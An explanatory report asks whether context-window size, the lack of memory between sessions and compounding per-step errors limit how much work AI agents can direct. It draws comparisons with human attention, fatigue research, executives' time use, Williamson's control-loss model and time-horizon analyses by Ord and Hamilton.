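# Context windows, memory and compounding errors as limits on what AI agents can direct

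## The question, and where an agent's working limits come from

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It acts through tools such as a file editor or a web browser, reads the results and decides what to do next. Some agents, called orchestrators, divide a job into parts and assign them to other agents, called subagents. Human managers can direct only a limited amount of work because they tire, forget things and can attend to only a few matters at a time. Does anything similar limit how much work current AI agents can direct?

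Three obvious things could restrict how much an AI agent can direct. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, an agent loses whatever it has not written down when a run ends, and success rates fall as tasks get longer. Whether they do restrict it depends on where they come from, and all three come largely from the way the agent's loop works.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

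1. The software gathers its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into one text, the prompt.
2. The model reads the prompt as a series of tokens (units of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word) and produces a reply.
3. If the reply asks for a tool, for instance a command that prints a file, the software runs the command and appends both the request and its output to the prompt.
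4. The software sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model replies with a message to the user instead of a tool request.

In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The agent's first command prints the README, and its text stays in the prompt. When the user later complains that the diagram lacks a bike shed, the next prompt contains the original request, the printed file, the agent's closing message and the complaint. Codex resends all of it with each request because its requests are stateless, which means the server does not rely on any record of earlier ones.

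Everything in this arrangement except the model is scaffolding, the software that supplies tools, manages the context, divides tasks and checks results. Many engineers call it the "harness."

### What fills a context window

The context window is the maximum amount of text, in tokens, that a model can take into account at once, including its own output. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* lists what takes up space: the standing instructions, every message, every tool result, images, tool definitions, and the reasoning the model writes before it answers. On Anthropic's recent models, the reasoning from earlier turns stays in the window by default.

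In late 2026 most frontier models have context windows of about a million tokens. Anthropic gives that figure for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's new frontier model, and TrustList's software directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists the same limits for it. Google's four Gemini 4 models have a million tokens each, as TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports from the vendors' pages. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages of text, so a million tokens is about 2,500 pages.

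Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 with a context window of 200,000 tokens, and Opus 4.6 ten weeks later with a window of a million. Its top models have stayed at a million since February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a window of 400,000 tokens, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*.

A coding agent can use a million tokens in an afternoon. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, loads text before the user types anything. In the simulated session in Anthropic's *コンテキストウィンドウを探索する* (roughly, "Explore the context window"), the standing instructions take 4,200 tokens and a file of saved notes takes 680. The table assumes that each later step adds 2,500 tokens, with 500 for the model's reasoning and command and 2,000 for the file or test log that comes back. Real steps vary widely, so the table also gives a smaller and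 a larger value.

| Tokens added per step | Steps to fill 200,000 tokens | Steps to fill 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| 500 | 390 | 1,990 |
| 2,500 | 78 | 398 |
| 10,000 | 19 | 99 |

At two steps a minute, the agent in the middle row would fill the smaller window in about 40 minutes and the larger in a little over three hours. This fits Bolin's remark that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in one turn and exhaust the window. Some work fills the window faster. In Anthropic's *Kontextfenster mit 1 Mio. Tokens ist jetzt für Opus 4.6 und Sonnet*, the German version of a product announcement, a customer says that Claude Code can use more than 100,000 tokens just searching logs, databases and source code. This is a testimonial in a sales document, but the number is plausible because server logs can be very long.

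When an agent's window fills, it can keep working through compaction, which replaces the older part of the session with a summary and continues in a fresh window. Codex does this automatically once the conversation passes a set length. In an early version, the user typed a command and the model wrote a plain summary. The current version also passes along an encrypted item that, according to Bolin, preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. Either way, the new window contains less information than the old one, and the agent has to choose what to keep before it knows what the rest of the task will need. The customer in Anthropic's announcement complained that after compaction, details vanished and debugging went in circles.

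### Why a larger window costs more

The obvious remedy is a bigger window, but the main obstacle is the computation and storage it requires. Language models generally rely on attention, which in its standard form relates each token to every token before it. A text of *n* tokens has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 such pairs, so doubling its length roughly quadruples the attention computation, and going from 200,000 tokens to a million multiplies it by about 25. Storage grows only in proportion to length. The system keeps intermediate results for every token to avoid recomputing them, and these occupy scarce fast memory for as long as the session is active.

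Each step of the loop also resends the whole history. In the example above, at 2,500 tokens per step, the 78 requests that fill the smaller window contain about 7.9 million input tokens in total, and the 398 requests that fill the larger one contain about 199 million. Developers avoid most of this repeated processing with prompt caching, which reuses stored results for the unchanged beginning of a prompt. With caching, Bolin says, the computation needed to run the model grows linearly with the conversation instead of quadratically. This saving is easily lost, as when a bug in Codex listed some tools in an inconsistent order and caused cache misses.

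Prices reflect some of this. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra and doubles the rate for the whole request if it exceeds 272,000 tokens. A request with 100,000 uncached tokens therefore costs $1 before any output, and one with 900,000 costs $18. TrustList also gives storage prices for GPT-6.2 Astra of $10 per million tokens to write text to the cache for 30 minutes and $20 for 12 hours. But prices are only a loose guide to underlying costs, since Anthropic bills most of its million-token models at one rate across the whole window.

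The quadratic growth may not be permanent either. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) announces a model with a four-million-token window and a form of sparse attention, which relates each token to only some of the others. The company reports that the first token of a reply takes 10.28 seconds with a million-token prompt and 45.00 seconds with a four-million-token prompt. That is 4.4 times the wait for four times the text, whereas purely quadratic growth would give 16 times. These are the vendor's own figures, and they don't show how well the model uses all that text.

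### Why nothing remains after a session

A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers set by training, and ordinary use does not change them. An agent that has spent three hours learning a company's software has the same weights as when it started, and everything it found out is in the context window. Anthropic likewise describes the window as a "working memory", separate from the data it trained the model on.

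A session is one continuous run of an agent, and it starts with only what the user or the scaffolding places in the window. Anything that should outlast the session has to go into a memory store, which is a set of files or a database where the agent keeps notes that later sessions can read. The 680-token file in the Claude Code simulation is a memory store of the simplest kind, and is less than two pages long by Anthropic's conversion of tokens to pages.

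*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, treats window size, memory and the ability to finish long tasks as independent properties. Context length belongs to the model, the number of steps to the task, and memory to the system as a whole. A small window can be enough for a long task if the agent's scaffolding summarizes aggressively, but an agent whose sessions all start blank has no long-term memory, however large its window.

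Another measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, so a four-hour time horizon does not mean that the agent runs for four hours.

### Three comparisons with people

**Context window and attention span.** An agent's context window, like a person's attention span, limits what information can affect a decision at any one moment. The window can hold far more text, since nobody can keep 2,500 pages in mind word for word. But accuracy falls as the context grows, even when the needed information is present. Developers call this context rot. So an instruction can be in the window and still not affect what the agent does, much as a manager can overlook a memo on their desk.

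**Memory store and human recall.** People form memories without trying, and their recollections fade and shift. A memory store contains only notes that the agent or its scaffolding wrote. Each note stays word for word the same until something overwrites it, and many other agents can have a copy. The agent can still write a note that is wrong, or fail to find the right one later.

**Falling reliability and fatigue.** Agents fail more often on longer tasks, which can resemble human fatigue, but only in its outward effect. An agent does not tire with hours worked. In a system like Codex, the software sends the full history to a model with unchanged weights at every step. If someone copied the prompt from step 400 into a new session, the model would be in the same position as one that had been running for three hours, so whatever has got worse by step 400 is in the text of the prompt.

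Agents fail long tasks more often than short ones partly because long tasks have more steps at which something can go wrong. This would be true even if an agent's per-step reliability (the probability that it carries out one step correctly) never changed, and it would be true of a perfectly rested person. But per-step reliability also falls as the context window fills with old logs, abandoned plans and earlier mistakes, and this part of the decline resembles fatigue.

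A tired manager has to sleep but wakes up still knowing the project. An agent can start a new session within seconds, free of the old one's clutter, but it then knows the project only through its notes or a summary. Because clearing the clutter also erases the agent's memory of the work, much depends on the memory store.

### Two tests for a cap

All of these are limits of some kind. It doesn't follow that any of them is a cap, meaning a limit on how much can be directed that more spending, more copies or better scaffolding does not lift. Two tests help to tell the difference:

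- Does the limit stay when developers apply more money, more copies or better scaffolding?
- Does it bind the whole system, or only one session?

The context window illustrates these tests. It looks like a weak cap on the first test, because Anthropic's largest window grew fivefold in ten weeks and compaction lets a session run past the window's limit. It looks even weaker on the second. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents Google's new model for complex coding and analysis and includes orchestration among its uses. TecAdmin describes the model directing parallel subagents that run on a smaller model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Each agent has its own million-token window, so ten subagents and an orchestrator could hold 11 million tokens between them.

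No single session would hold all of it, though. Suppose one subagent learns that a database stores times in UTC, and another learns that the billing code expects local time. Neither fact looks important alone, so neither subagent reports what it found, and the orchestrator can't notice the conflict. A larger window for the orchestrator would not help, because the facts never reach it. A better rule for what subagents report might help, as might a shared store that the orchestrator can search. If such measures work, the limit came from the scaffolding, but if the problem persists under every arrangement that people try, it begins to look like a limit on the whole system.

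This makes the first test hard to apply. Chen and colleagues report a recurring finding that the harness often limits how long a task an agent can complete more than the underlying model does, and they list separating the two effects among the field's open measurement problems. An agent's failure in a poor harness is therefore weak evidence of a cap.

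## What studies of people show about attention, fatigue and control

One person's energy and attention are limited, but some chief executives run companies with revenue in the billions because other people attend to most of the work. A manager's personal limits are therefore separate from the losses that come with delegating. Psychologists have run experiments on attention, memory and fatigue, while most of what is known about delegation comes from executives' diaries and economic models.

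### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators kept missing German submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why in 1943, according to the review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In his best-known test, people watched a clock hand and responded when it made an irregular jump. The sessions lasted more than two hours, and *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* reports that even highly motivated people could not stay attentive that long without making mistakes. Psychologists call this decline in attention the vigilance decrement.

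*Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that, in earlier work, the decline typically happens within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15. It comes sooner in harder tasks and is larger when the signals are brief.

Researchers agree that people detect fewer targets as time goes on, but they disagree about why. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review 75 years of this work and describe two possible causes. People may get worse at telling targets from non-targets, or they may start to want stronger evidence before they respond, and both can happen at once. Suppose an operator starts a shift by reporting 80% of targets and raising a false alarm on 10% of non-targets. An hour later the operator reports only 60% of targets. If false alarms are still at 10%, the operator has become worse at telling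 the two apart. If false alarms have fallen to 3%, the operator can tell them apart about as well as before but has become more cautious. *Beyond detection rate* criticizes the common practice of recording only detections, which can't separate these cases.

It is also unclear how much of this applies to management. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* points out that many laboratory vigilance tasks are boring and involve little work, which is usually not true of a manager's day. The management work most like these tasks is routine checking, such as reading forty similar expense reports to find the one with an error. The experiments give good reason to expect a manager to read the fortieth report less well than the first.

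### Holding several things in mind

Working memory is the small store of information a person can keep active and use at one time. The psychologist George Miller estimated in the 1950s that it holds about seven items. Nelson Cowan later revised this to four chunks, give or take one, where a chunk is a group of items the person treats as a unit. Without rehearsal, the contents last only 15 to 20 seconds, according to the review *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*.

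*Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* explains that Cowan's estimate applies when people get as little help as possible from grouping and long-term memory. With that help they can hold much more. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example of 911 007 101 123, twelve digits that form only four chunks for someone who recognizes each group. The same article cites experiments in which people could hold about eight digits, nearly six concrete words, four or five colors, and one or two shaded cubes. Everyone in this field accepts that the capacity is small, but *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* describes a continuing debate over how to define and measure it.

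This limits how many considerations a manager can weigh in one decision. Someone who has run a warehouse for ten years can treat "the usual January backlog" as a single chunk, while a newcomer must track the staffing, the returns and the late trucks separately. The limit has much less bearing on how many people a manager can direct over a month, because managers write things down and deal with them one at a time.

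### Does self-control run out?

Fatigue is the most disputed of the personal limits. In 1998 Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed that self-control draws on a limited supply, so using it on one task leaves less for the next, an effect they called ego depletion. If they were right, a manager who spent the morning holding back in difficult meetings would have less self-control left for the afternoon's decisions.

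A 2010 meta-analysis by Martin Hagger and colleagues covered 198 tests from 83 studies and found an average depletion effect of *d* = 0.62, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. With an effect that large, a randomly chosen person from the rested group would outperform one from the depleted group about 67% of the time. But small studies are more likely to be published when they find large effects, which inflates the average. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, acknowledge that another team's correction for this bias brought the effect close to zero.

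Hagger and Chatzisarantis then led a replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. Drummond and Philipp (2017), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, describe the design: people did an easy or difficult task involving the letter "e", and then a test of their reaction times when dealing with conflicting information. The effect size was 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objected that the "e" task may not have been depleting. The replication left out the first stage of Baumeister's version, in which people got into the habit of crossing out every "e" before having to override that habit under more complicated rules.

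Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, put the habit back. They tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories, each of which used one of two procedures:

- In 20 laboratories, everyone crossed out every "e" on a page. Half of them then had to follow new rules that depended on the neighboring vowels. Afterwards all of them tried to trace geometric figures, some of which were impossible, and the experimenters recorded how long they kept at it.
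- In the other 16, people wrote a story about a recent trip, and half of them had to avoid words containing the letters A and N. Everyone then answered estimation questions, such as how many seeds a watermelon has.

The average effect was 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.14. At that size, the rested person would do better than the tired one about 52% of the time. The data were 4.4 times as likely under no effect as under the team's chosen alternative, an effect of around 0.30. Participants rated the hard tasks as much more effortful, so the small effect wasn't because those tasks felt easy.

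The team's rules excluded 30% of participants, and with everyone included the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant. People who felt more fatigued after the hard task showed a larger effect, though this came from an exploratory analysis. In the tracing task, people in the depletion group gave up about 27 seconds sooner, out of roughly 17 minutes. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that the experiment neither confirms nor refutes ego depletion. It can't rule out depletion from other tasks, but the large effect that made the theory famous looks very unlikely. The experiments tested only the after-effects of short tasks, so the results don't apply to a missed night's sleep or a fourteen-hour day.

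### Where executives' time goes

In *How CEOs Manage Time*, Porter and Nohria followed 27 chief executives of large companies, with average revenue of $13.1 billion, for 13 weeks each. The executives' assistants recorded their activities in 15-minute blocks, day and night, covering nearly 60,000 hours in total. On average, the executives worked 62.5 hours a week and had 37 meetings, which took up 72% of their working time.

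The executives spent 28% of their working time alone, or about 17 hours a week. Only 18% of this came in blocks of two hours or more, so the average executive had roughly three hours a week for long, uninterrupted thought. They spent about 36% of their working time reacting to events as they came up.

These executives all took part in a Harvard workshop for new chief executives, so they may not be typical. *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* (Bandiera, Prat and colleagues, 2020) covers a much broader group, using one-week diaries from 1,114 chief executives of manufacturing firms in six countries. The diaries were collected through daily phone calls with the executives or their assistants. The median firm had 300 employees. On average, the executives recorded 50 hours a week and spent 70% of that time interacting with others. They spent only 4% of their time on emergencies, a narrower category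 than Porter and Nohria's "reactive" time.

Bandiera and colleagues also found evidence that how executives spend their time affects the company. An algorithm placed the diaries on a scale from "managers", who visited plants and held one-on-one meetings, often with production staff, to "leaders", who held larger meetings with senior executives and people from several departments. A move of one standard deviation toward the leader end was associated with 7% higher sales, after allowing for labor, capital and other features of the firm. The gain appeared gradually, over about three years after a new chief executive arrived. But the team's model suggests that some firms do better with a manager, and that 17% of firms had the wrong type of chief executive.

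Neither study shows how much more these people could have directed with more hours. A full calendar may reflect a hard limit on attention or a habit of booking an hour for meetings that could take 15 minutes, which some of Porter and Nohria's executives admitted to.

### Why more information can make it worse

In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that giving an overloaded manager better information can backfire, because information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. He wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". An organization with plentiful information therefore has to decide how to allocate its scarce attention.

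A report therefore helps a manager only if it saves more attention than it takes to read. Ten subordinates who each send a two-page summary of a twenty-page document save their manager 180 pages of reading. If they also attach the documents "for reference" and the manager feels obliged to look through them, the summaries add 20 pages instead. Porter and Nohria found a similar problem with email. People constantly copied chief executives on messages that didn't require their involvement, and the executives felt pressure to reply.

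In *Attention and Organizations*, Jonaityte and Warglien discuss how control systems, communication and incentives guide attention inside organizations. An instruction to report only orders more than a week late is a simple control system. The manager doesn't have to read about the other orders, but may miss an important problem with one that is six days late.

### How many people one manager can direct

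A manager's span of control is the number of people who report directly to them. Porter and Nohria's figures allow an estimate of how much a wider span would reduce the time each person gets. The executives they studied spent 70% of their time on people inside the company, and 21% of that time with only their direct reports, or about nine hours a week. If they spent those hours entirely in one-on-one meetings, each of ten direct reports would get about 55 minutes a week, and each of twenty would get under half an hour.

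Adding subordinates also adds pairs of people whose work might conflict. Five subordinates make 10 pairs, ten make 45 and twenty make 190. Most of those 190 pairs need no attention if the twenty run separate shops that rarely deal with each other, but many do if they are designing parts of one aircraft. A single number for the right span of control would be misleading because the right span depends on how much help each person needs and how much their work overlaps.

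How much time executives have depends partly on how good their direct reports are. Porter and Nohria report that executives lost time when they had to do or clean up work that their direct reports should have handled. The executives' most common regret was not setting high enough standards when choosing those people.

### What delegation loses

Managers can direct more people than their span of control allows by adding layers. If everyone directs five people, there are 25 people two layers below the director and 3,125 people five layers below. The director needs to talk only to the five people in the first layer. But instructions to the lower layers pass through other people, each of whom may misunderstand them, leave something out or have other priorities.

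The economist Oliver Williamson modeled this in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). In the simplest form of his model, each layer passes on a fraction *a* of the director's intentions, so *n* layers pass on *a*ⁿ. If each layer passes on 0.9, five layers pass on 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The other 41% is the control loss, the share lost on the way down.

| Fraction each layer passes on | 1 layer | 3 layers | 5 layers | 8 layers |
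|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Control loss doesn't stop a company from growing by itself. With a span of five and *a* = 0.9, three layers give 125 workers at the bottom, who do as much of what the director wants as 91 perfectly directed workers would. A fourth layer raises this to 410, but it takes 625 workers to do it. Suppose a worker costs 70% of what their work would be worth if it followed the director's intentions completely. At three layers each worker produces 73% of that value and the company makes a small profit. At four layers each produces only 66%, so the company loses money on every one of them and should have stopped at three. (Paying the managers would tighten the limit further.)

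The result is very sensitive to cost. If workers cost 30% instead of 70%, the same calculation allows eleven layers and about 49 million workers, far more than any company employs. The model explains how control loss could limit a company's size, but predicting the limit requires good estimates of both *a* and the costs.

Span and layers also trade off. To direct 10,000 workers, a company with a span of ten needs four layers and one with a span of five needs six. At *a* = 0.9, four layers pass on 0.66 and six pass on 0.53, which favors the wider span. But a manager with ten subordinates has less time for each. If that lowers *a* to 0.85, four layers pass on only 0.52, slightly less than the six layers of the narrower span.

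### Objections to the model

The best-known objection concerns workers who understand their instructions but don't follow them. Calvo and a co-author showed that the loss across layers may limit a company's size if workers know when someone is checking, because they can slack off the rest of the time, but that the number of layers sets no limit if workers can't tell.

For example, suppose that working properly costs an employee effort worth $20 a day, and that being caught slacking costs them $500. If the supervisor checks on a random 5% of days, a day of slacking has an expected cost of $25, which is more than the $20 of effort it saves. If the supervisor always checks on the first Monday of the month, the number of checks is about the same, but the employee can slack off on all the other days. The analysis also gives a reason to pay people more at higher levels, even when they are no more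 able than those below.

This works well against slacking but does little about honest misunderstanding. An employee who has misread an instruction will carry it out wrongly whether or not anyone is checking that day, and may not know there is anything to correct. To catch the misunderstanding, the supervisor has to compare the work with what the director wanted, which takes attention.

In the model, the company is also a single chain, and nothing lost along it is recovered. Real executives also deal directly with people further down the chain. Those in Porter and Nohria's study spent 32% of their internal time with a broader group of about a hundred senior managers, 14% with lower-level managers and 6% with rank-and-file employees. They spent a quarter of all their working time on reviews, which can catch a mistake before it spreads. If reviews recover half of what each layer loses, *a*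 rises from 0.9 to 0.95 and five layers pass on 0.77 instead of 0.59. A clear strategy also helps, because people who understand what the company is trying to do can make many decisions without instructions. Some departures from the director's intentions are improvements, made by people who know more about the work.

Evidence from the economy as a whole doesn't settle the matter. Canback argues in *Limits of Firm Size* that if size had no disadvantages, companies should keep merging until only one was left, and if each industry had an ideal company size, a growing economy should split into more and more companies. Neither is happening. Canback found no systematic studies of the disadvantages of size, though many authorities had mentioned them.

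### What a comparable limit on AI would look like

Limits on one person's attention and stamina don't cap what an organization can do. A radar station can change operators every fifteen minutes, and a chief executive can hand a decision to someone with time to think about it. Control loss is more likely to limit an organization, because hiring more people doesn't remove it and may add another layer of management.

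An AI limit comparable to the vigilance decrement would be a fall in accuracy as an agent checks more items of equal difficulty. It would count as a cap only if it remained when developers split the items among fresh sessions. To test span of control, an experimenter could give one orchestrator five, ten and then twenty subagents, keep each subagent's task the same, and see whether the combined result gets worse. If it does, the experimenter could then add orchestrators in between and see whether the result improves.

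Measuring control loss requires a different experiment, in which the experimenter sends the same job through one, three and five layers of agents and scores each result against the original request. A steady loss at each layer would match Williamson's model, but it would cap what agents can direct only if reviews and better instructions could not reduce it at a reasonable cost. The experimenter should also report who reviews the work. In a company, reviewers often catch a mistake because they know something the author didn't, and a copy of the same model with the same notes might not have that advantage.

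## Mathematical models of how errors compound

If a task has *H* steps, an agent gets each one right independently with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the task, then the agent succeeds with probability *p*ᴴ. This has the same form as Williamson's model of a chain of command, in which each layer loses part of the director's intentions and *n* layers pass on a fraction *a*ⁿ of them.

The agent succeeds half the time at the length *H* where *p*ᴴ = 0.5, so *H* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*. Replacing 0.5 with 0.8 or 0.99 gives the lengths for higher success rates.

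| Per-step reliability | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 | under 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

For small error rates, the 50% length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. An improvement in accuracy from 99% to 99.5% per step would be hard to notice in a test of single steps, but it raises the 50% length from 69 steps to 138. The coding agent in the earlier example needed 398 steps to fill a million-token window. It would complete them all without a mistake only 2% of the time at 99% accuracy per step, and 67% of the time at 99.9%.

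Working in parallel doesn't stop errors from compounding. If an orchestrator splits a job among twenty subagents and every part must be right, *H* is 20 even though they all work at once. The whole job comes out right 36% of the time if each subagent is 95% reliable, and 82% of the time if each is 99% reliable.

### Adding recovery

Agents fix many of their own mistakes. A coding agent that misspells a variable name usually gets an error message and corrects the spelling. If an agent makes a mistake on a fraction *e* of its steps, and repairs a fraction *r* of those mistakes before they do any harm, its effective error rate is *e*(1 − *r*). An agent that makes mistakes on 1% of steps and repairs 90% of them has an effective error rate of 0.1%, which raises the task length it can complete half the time from 69 steps to 693. If each repair takes five extra steps, the agent does only about 5%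 more work.

The success rate still falls towards zero on very long tasks, because one step in a thousand contains a mistake that nobody ever fixes. It levels off above zero if the agent can return to an old mistake at any time and fix it. Suppose that at each step an agent has a 1% chance of going wrong if it is on track, and a 9% chance of recovering if it is off track. Over a long task it is on track for about 0.09 / (0.01 + 0.09) = 90% of the steps. Its chance of finishing on track is therefore also near 90%, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000.

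Some mistakes can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file. If these happen on 0.1% of steps, the exponential decline returns, and the 90% falls to 45% by step 693. On long tasks, the number of permanent mistakes therefore matters more than the total number.

### LeCun's argument against language models

The best-known use of this formula is Yann LeCun's argument that language models can't be reliable over long outputs. These models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time and base each on the ones before it. If every token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and later tokens can't bring it back, then an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) traces the best-known version of the argument to a 2022 paper by LeCun.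 PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was still making the argument in September 2025.

With an error rate of 1% per token, a model would have an even chance of writing about 70 tokens, or a short paragraph, without an error. To write 10,000 tokens correctly half the time, it would need an error rate of about 0.007%. Models do write long programs that run, so either they make extremely few errors per token or most of their errors aren't fatal.

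Miranda accepts the algebra but questions its three assumptions: that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that a model can't recover from them. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) cites a 2024 interview in which LeCun conceded that independence is a strong assumption. Miranda suggests comparing the formula with a two-state model of recovery like the one above, to see which better fits the success rates of systems that include a verifier (a program, such as a proof checker, that accepts or rejects each piece of work). The post gives no results for this comparison.

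Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that the error rate varies widely between tokens. They cite research in which only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended much on distant context. They call these key tokens, and think the rest become almost error-free as context builds up. An answer with *k* key tokens then has a roughly (1 − *e*)ᵏ chance of being correct, where *e* is the error rate on key tokens.

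How much this helps depends on how *k*, the number of key tokens, grows with length. Take a 10,000-token answer with a 1% error rate on key tokens and no errors elsewhere. If 9% of the tokens are key, there are 900 of them and the answer is correct about 0.01% of the time. If *k* grows with the square root of length, there are 100 and the answer is correct 37% of the time. If the task never needs more than 20 key decisions, the answer is correct at least 82% of the time, however long it is. Arbuzov and colleagues' argument that accuracy declines more slowly than exponentially depends on their hypothesis that *k* grows more slowly than length. The 9% figure doesn't establish that hypothesis, because accuracy would still decline exponentially if the share stayed at 9%. They acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their model together on one benchmark.

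Errors also come in clusters, since one wrong early decision leads to many wrong tokens. This makes the formula too pessimistic for a given average error rate. If a model writes 100 answers of 100 tokens each and makes 100 errors at random, about 37 of the answers will have no errors. If the errors come in clusters of ten, at least 90 will have none.

The replies to LeCun are convincing about the formula, but they don't show that long tasks are safe. Agents have a better chance of recovering from errors than a model writing text without feedback, because they run commands and read the results. But those results usually don't reveal that an agent has misread the user's request.

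### Ord's half-life

The steps in a real task are hard to count, because one agent may edit a file in a single step while another takes five. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, instead measured a task's length by how long a person needs to complete it. He used data from METR, a research organization that times skilled people on mostly software-related tasks and gives the same tasks to agents.

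Ord's model assumes a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next moment of a task, given no failure so far. If it never changes, an agent's success rate on tasks of length *t* is

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is the 50% time horizon. Ord compares this to radioactive decay, with T₅₀ as the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes a day's work half the time completes two days' work a quarter of the time. Ord suggested that long tasks might consist of many subtasks, where failing any one of them fails the whole.

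Ord's model also predicts time horizons at higher success rates. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about a seventieth and the 99.9% horizon about a seven-hundredth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. The measured figure was 15 minutes, a difference small enough to be noise. But METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) puts the 80% horizons at roughly a fifth of the 50% horizons overall, which fits the model less well.

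A constant hazard rate fits people even less well. People in METR's data succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half, and still succeeded on more than 20% of tasks that took 12 hours. A constant hazard rate would give 0.4% at 12 hours. Ord's essay says 6.25%, but that contradicts his own rule that doubling a task's length squares the success rate. Ord suggested that people may be better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the curve may look flatter because it combines people of different abilities.

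### Hamilton's fit and Ord's retraction

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton reanalyzed METR's data with a Weibull distribution, which adds one number, the shape parameter *k*, to Ord's model:

S(t) = 0.5^((t/T₅₀)^k)

When *k* is 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's model. The hazard falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. With *k* = 0.6, for example, an agent's hazard four hours into a task would be 57% of its hazard one hour in.

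Ord withdrew his earlier hypothesis in February 2026, saying in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard. He was convinced because Hamilton's estimates of *k* were significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, since a formula with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Ord puts *k* at about 0.6 for most models and 0.37 for people. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gives Hamilton's range for the best models as 0.6 to 0.9, so Ord's 0.6 is near the lower end.

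| Task length, relative to T₅₀ | *k* = 1 | *k* = 0.9 | *k* = 0.6 | *k* = 0.37 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One tenth | 93% | 92% | 84% | 74% |
| One quarter | 84% | 82% | 74% | 66% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times | 6% | 9% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 0.4% | 6% | 20% |

For a given T₅₀, a lower *k* means a higher success rate on tasks longer than T₅₀ and a lower one on shorter tasks. If a person and an agent had the same T₅₀, the person, whose *k* is lower, would succeed on 31% of tasks four times that long, compared with 20% for the agent. The agent would do better on tasks shorter than T₅₀.

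Newer models had longer time horizons mainly because their hazard was lower throughout a task, while *k* barely changed. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to be an exception, with a *k* closer to that of humans, because its 50% horizon was very long and its 80% horizon only average. But its estimated *k* was similar to other models'. This puzzled Ord, who suggested that the data for any one model may be too noisy to support strong conclusions.

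### Why the 99% horizon is nearly unknown

A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised usually cares more about 99% success than 50%, and the models' predictions differ most at the higher rate. For an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of three and a half minutes. A Weibull curve with *k* = 0.9 gives about two minutes, and one with *k* = 0.6 gives 12 seconds.

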